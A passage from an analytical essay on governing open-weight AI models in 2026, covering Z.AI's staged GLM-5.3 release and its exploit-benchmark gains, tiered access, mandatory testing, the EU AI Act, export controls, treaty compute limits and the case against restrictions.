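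Z.AI could still have changed its mind during the two weeks before it released the weights. After that, it could not control how people modified or used them, as the company acknowledged, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.AI's guardrails as temporary and those of OpenAI and Anthropic as permanent. Staging a release delays the loss of control but does not prevent it if the developer always publishes the weights in the end.

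The delay also came late because Z.AI had already published, on 16 June, the weights of GLM-5.2, which was built on the same base model as GLM-5.3. The newer model's card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, which follows the initial training, and reports that hacking ability grew "faster than we expected".

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2 | 84.5 |
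| ExploitBench | Developing exploits for real vulnerabilities | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | Tasks solved out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | Tasks solved out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

This is probably the most direct evidence so far for premise 2 in a dangerous field. Within two months of GLM-5.2's release, further training of the same base model had more than doubled its exploitation scores, and the growth surprised the people doing the training. However, Z.AI ran these tests itself, with chips, expertise and practice environments that few outsiders have. It may also have started from an earlier version of the weights it published. Still, a well-funded group could have tried something similar with GLM-5.2, and delaying GLM-5.3 did nothing to prevent that. If this line of models ever became catastrophically dangerous, GLM-5.2 might turn out to be the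 decisive release.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes lasting tiers of access in *Beyond the Binary*. Most models would stay open. When a model exceeds safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, under checks like those that UK Biobank applies to its medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, without handling its weights. The think tank accepts that some models may eventually be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

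Verified downloads can leak, as happened after Meta gave the first LLaMA model to approved researchers. If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. A sandbox avoids this problem because its operator keeps the weights and can shut the sandbox down. However, some safety research needs the weights themselves, and somebody has to pay to run the sandbox.

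Concordia AI and Z.AI sort similar options into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models without restrictions, but they stage or gate access to yellow-zone models and suspend the release of red-zone models. Concordia AI and Z.AI concede that if a published model later moves into the red zone, its developers can't reverse the release and must rely on measures taken by others. The argument concerns this case, and the zones help with it only if developers classify the model correctly before publishing it.

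GLM-5.3's licence also requires hosting companies above a certain revenue to pass a security review by Z.AI, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. The rest of the licence closely follows the permissive MIT licence and expressly allows fine-tuning, as noze's *GLM-5.3* points out. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the ordinary MIT licence without this condition, and by 2 September it had almost five times as many downloads as GLM-5.3. The review could make large hosts more careful, but it doesn't apply to someone who runs the model privately.

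### Mandatory testing and legal duties

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He noted that industry proposals for such tests would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. Tech Policy Press also sees no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk, though it calls banning them a terrible idea.

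Such a law would at least put testing before release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out, when it was too late for anyone to withhold the model because of the result. Earlier testing would have given Z.AI or a regulator that choice.

A perfectly accurate test of GLM-5.2 in June wouldn't have settled how dangerous the weights could become, because it would have found less than half the ExploitBench score that the base model supported by August. To respond to premise 3, a law has to require worst-case tests of modified versions and add a safety margin. Amodei names the risks that testers should look for, but he doesn't propose a margin or explain how much later training the tests should allow for. A regulator would have to choose a margin that researchers can't yet justify.

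Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training. Developers would confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model during training and leave those parts out of the published weights. This would address the problem better than a pass-or-fail decision on release day, because the published weights would lack the ability. But researchers have shown it only at small scale, according to Concordia AI and Z.AI. Someone with suitable data might also train the missing ability back in.

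The European Union's AI Act already imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, even when their licences are open. These duties include evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents and protection against cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. *Beyond the Binary* notes that, because published models are hard to monitor, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on them. Incident reports will be patchy because developers can't see misuse on other people's machines.

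The law also places a provider's duties on anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is a sensible answer to premise 2, because responsibility moves to whoever makes the model more dangerous, but it is hard to decide which changes are significant. In guidance from July 2025, the European Commission suggested a rough test of whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1%, and the s1 training would fall far below the threshold despite its large effect. A threshold based on capability would fit the purpose better, but modifiers would have to run expensive tests to find out whether they had crossed it, and criminals would ignore either threshold.

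### Limits on who can build and publish

Testing in one country has little effect on a developer in another, so Amodei says testing would have to be global and include China. A commentary in Lawfare rejects the further conclusion that America can't regulate because China won't. The timing example with three developers partly supports the commentary, since one developer's restraint still gained several months.

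Export controls are the tool the US government has used most. They worked quickly on Claude Fable 5 in June because Anthropic ran the model on its own systems. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still reduce the risk from open weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, which don't include published weights. An article in Just Security warns that a control on open models would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the country. Another Just Security article argues that universities, startups and many governments can't build frontier models and will adapt open ones, so they would move to Chinese models if American companies stopped publishing. Fewer careful developers would then release open models, while the least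 careful would continue to do so.

A ban on American companies using Chinese models would do even less for safety. Amodei points out that people who want to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He prefers controls on chips and chipmaking machines. He claims that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because its own production is limited. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. His main reason is military. He fears authoritarian governments with superior AI, which would be equally dangerous whether or not they published the weights. Both measures would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, although he denies that this is his aim.

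Chip controls delay when a developer can first build a given model. In the earlier table, developer C could build it in month 9 and published it immediately. If controls delayed C until month 20, the model would still come out in month 18, when B published it. The controls would delay release by nine months, and any longer delay would also require B to hold back.

They do much less about weights that are already public, because improving a model can take so little hardware. The s1 team used 16 chips for 26 minutes. Any treaty would face the same difficulty. In November 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and enforce the ban by tracking chips. A separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for post-training would cover further training of existing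 models, including those whose weights are public.

That limit would stop a large effort to improve an old model but not a small one. Sixteen H100 chips can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations in 26 minutes, roughly 4,000 times less than the draft allows. Lowering the limit that far would outlaw much ordinary work, and inspectors would have to look for a few chips in an office rather than for a data centre. The draft could also slow the growth of C by prohibiting research that advances towards superintelligence. For published models, this ban may matter more than the compute limit, because people with old weights would have fewer new training methods to apply and no better models to distil.

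Agreement on a narrower subject might be easier. Amodei thinks China might cooperate to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons because it would suffer from them too. Coordination on speed also has some support. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a 28 July letter signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An agreement on pace would have to include open developers too, or it would give them time to catch up.

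### Raising the danger threshold

Toner proposes an adaptation buffer, the gap between the best models and the widely available ones, during which defences can improve. Developers can make better use of this buffer by giving defenders early access.

The effect of a head start depends on how fast defences improve. Suppose that defenders begin to improve D when they get the model, and that everyone else begins to improve C when the weights come out. If defenders get the model w months before release, and D and C rise by d and c points a month, the head start postpones the danger by

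d × w / (c − d)

months after release. In the earlier example C rises by 2 points a month and D by 1, so danger begins in month 40. Six months of early access postpones it to month 46. If D rose by 1.5 points a month, the same head start would be worth 18 months. Two weeks, the length of Z.AI's delay, would be worth two weeks in the first case and six in the second. These figures are too optimistic if outsiders can improve C before the release, as they could by working on GLM-5.2.

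Z.AI did give defenders some help. eWeek reports that by the day of the announcement, the company had recorded 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model. But finding a flaw doesn't raise D by itself. A volunteer has to write a fix, and users have to install it. The Firefox attacks by Ament and colleagues exploited the time before users installed a fix. A sensible delay would therefore depend on how long repairs take, which for many projects is surely longer than two weeks.

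In biology, a buffer of a few months helps only with measures that can take effect in that time. Concordia AI and Z.AI give the example of requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to check the sequences customers order. A government that had prepared could impose such a rule fairly quickly, but a vaccine against an unknown virus would take much longer.

The framework makes resilience part of the decision to release, so a country that had built these defences could safely accept a more capable open model. It also includes the caveat that openness lowers the overall risk only if defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers. This is the condition d > c, and nobody has measured either rate well.

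### The case against restrictions

The July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that restrictions would make the world less safe. Willison counts 235 signatories by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed after initially abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Many signatories would profit from wide use of open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips. But Google and OpenAI also sell leading closed models, so their support isn't simply a defence of their main product.

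On cyber defence, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and that defenders need models of comparable ability "to detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats", as CBS News quotes the letter. Hugging Face's use of an open model after closed ones refused to help supports this. Approving defenders in advance would avoid such refusals, but a host would have to identify them before the emergency, and a small company or a hospital in a poor country is unlikely to have been approved.

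The argument is strongest for hacking, where defenders can act on what they find. It gives much less reason to publish a model that helps with biological weapons. Amodei uses such weapons as his main example against the argument, though he accepts that open weights widen access and strengthen competition.

The signatories also object to concentrated power. If a few companies control the most capable models, each company becomes a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when a model fails or someone breaches it. The 18 days without Fable 5 showed how one government order can take a tool away from every customer. Open models have a similar weakness, because many products can inherit a flaw from one popular base model, but their users can switch to another model without asking permission.

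A rule that required American and Chinese approval for every dangerous release would let two governments decide which AI the rest of the world could own. Someone who fears government abuse more than terrorism could accept all four premises and still oppose such a rule. Open weights offer some protection against that abuse, because several competing hosts are harder to control than one. The protection is only partial, because running a model like Kimi K3 takes hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or a company willing to rent it out.

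ICLE, a law and economics think tank, concludes that policymakers should preserve a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread, and abandon export controls that don't achieve their purpose. This is compatible with restricting a very small number of models. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and the Centre for Future Generations would leave most of them open. The remaining disagreement is over which models to restrict, and whether governments would keep to that limit once they had the power to change it.

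### What the US and Chinese governments want

In summer 2026 the US government was mainly concerned with protecting American companies. On 23 July, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". A day later, Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them, with the stated purpose of protecting investment in American frontier models. On 14 August, after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they came to rival closed ones.

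Penalties for copying would not address the argument about release. They would apply to a harmless Chinese model distilled from an American one, but not to a dangerous model that an American company had trained from scratch. They could still delay some releases by making it harder for Chinese developers to keep up.

China's position was also unsettled. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source" but also warned about how AI was advancing, according to The Wire China. A week later, Uren reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. In September, the national standards committee TC260 updated its safety framework. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on safety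 rules, inform users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. None of these steps would prevent a model from being published.

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so a Chinese export restriction that barred developers from publishing the most capable ones would restrain the least cautious developers more than any rule Washington could impose on its own companies. But its purpose would probably be to keep valuable technology at home, and a government with that aim might exempt a dangerous model that it wanted the rest of the world to use.
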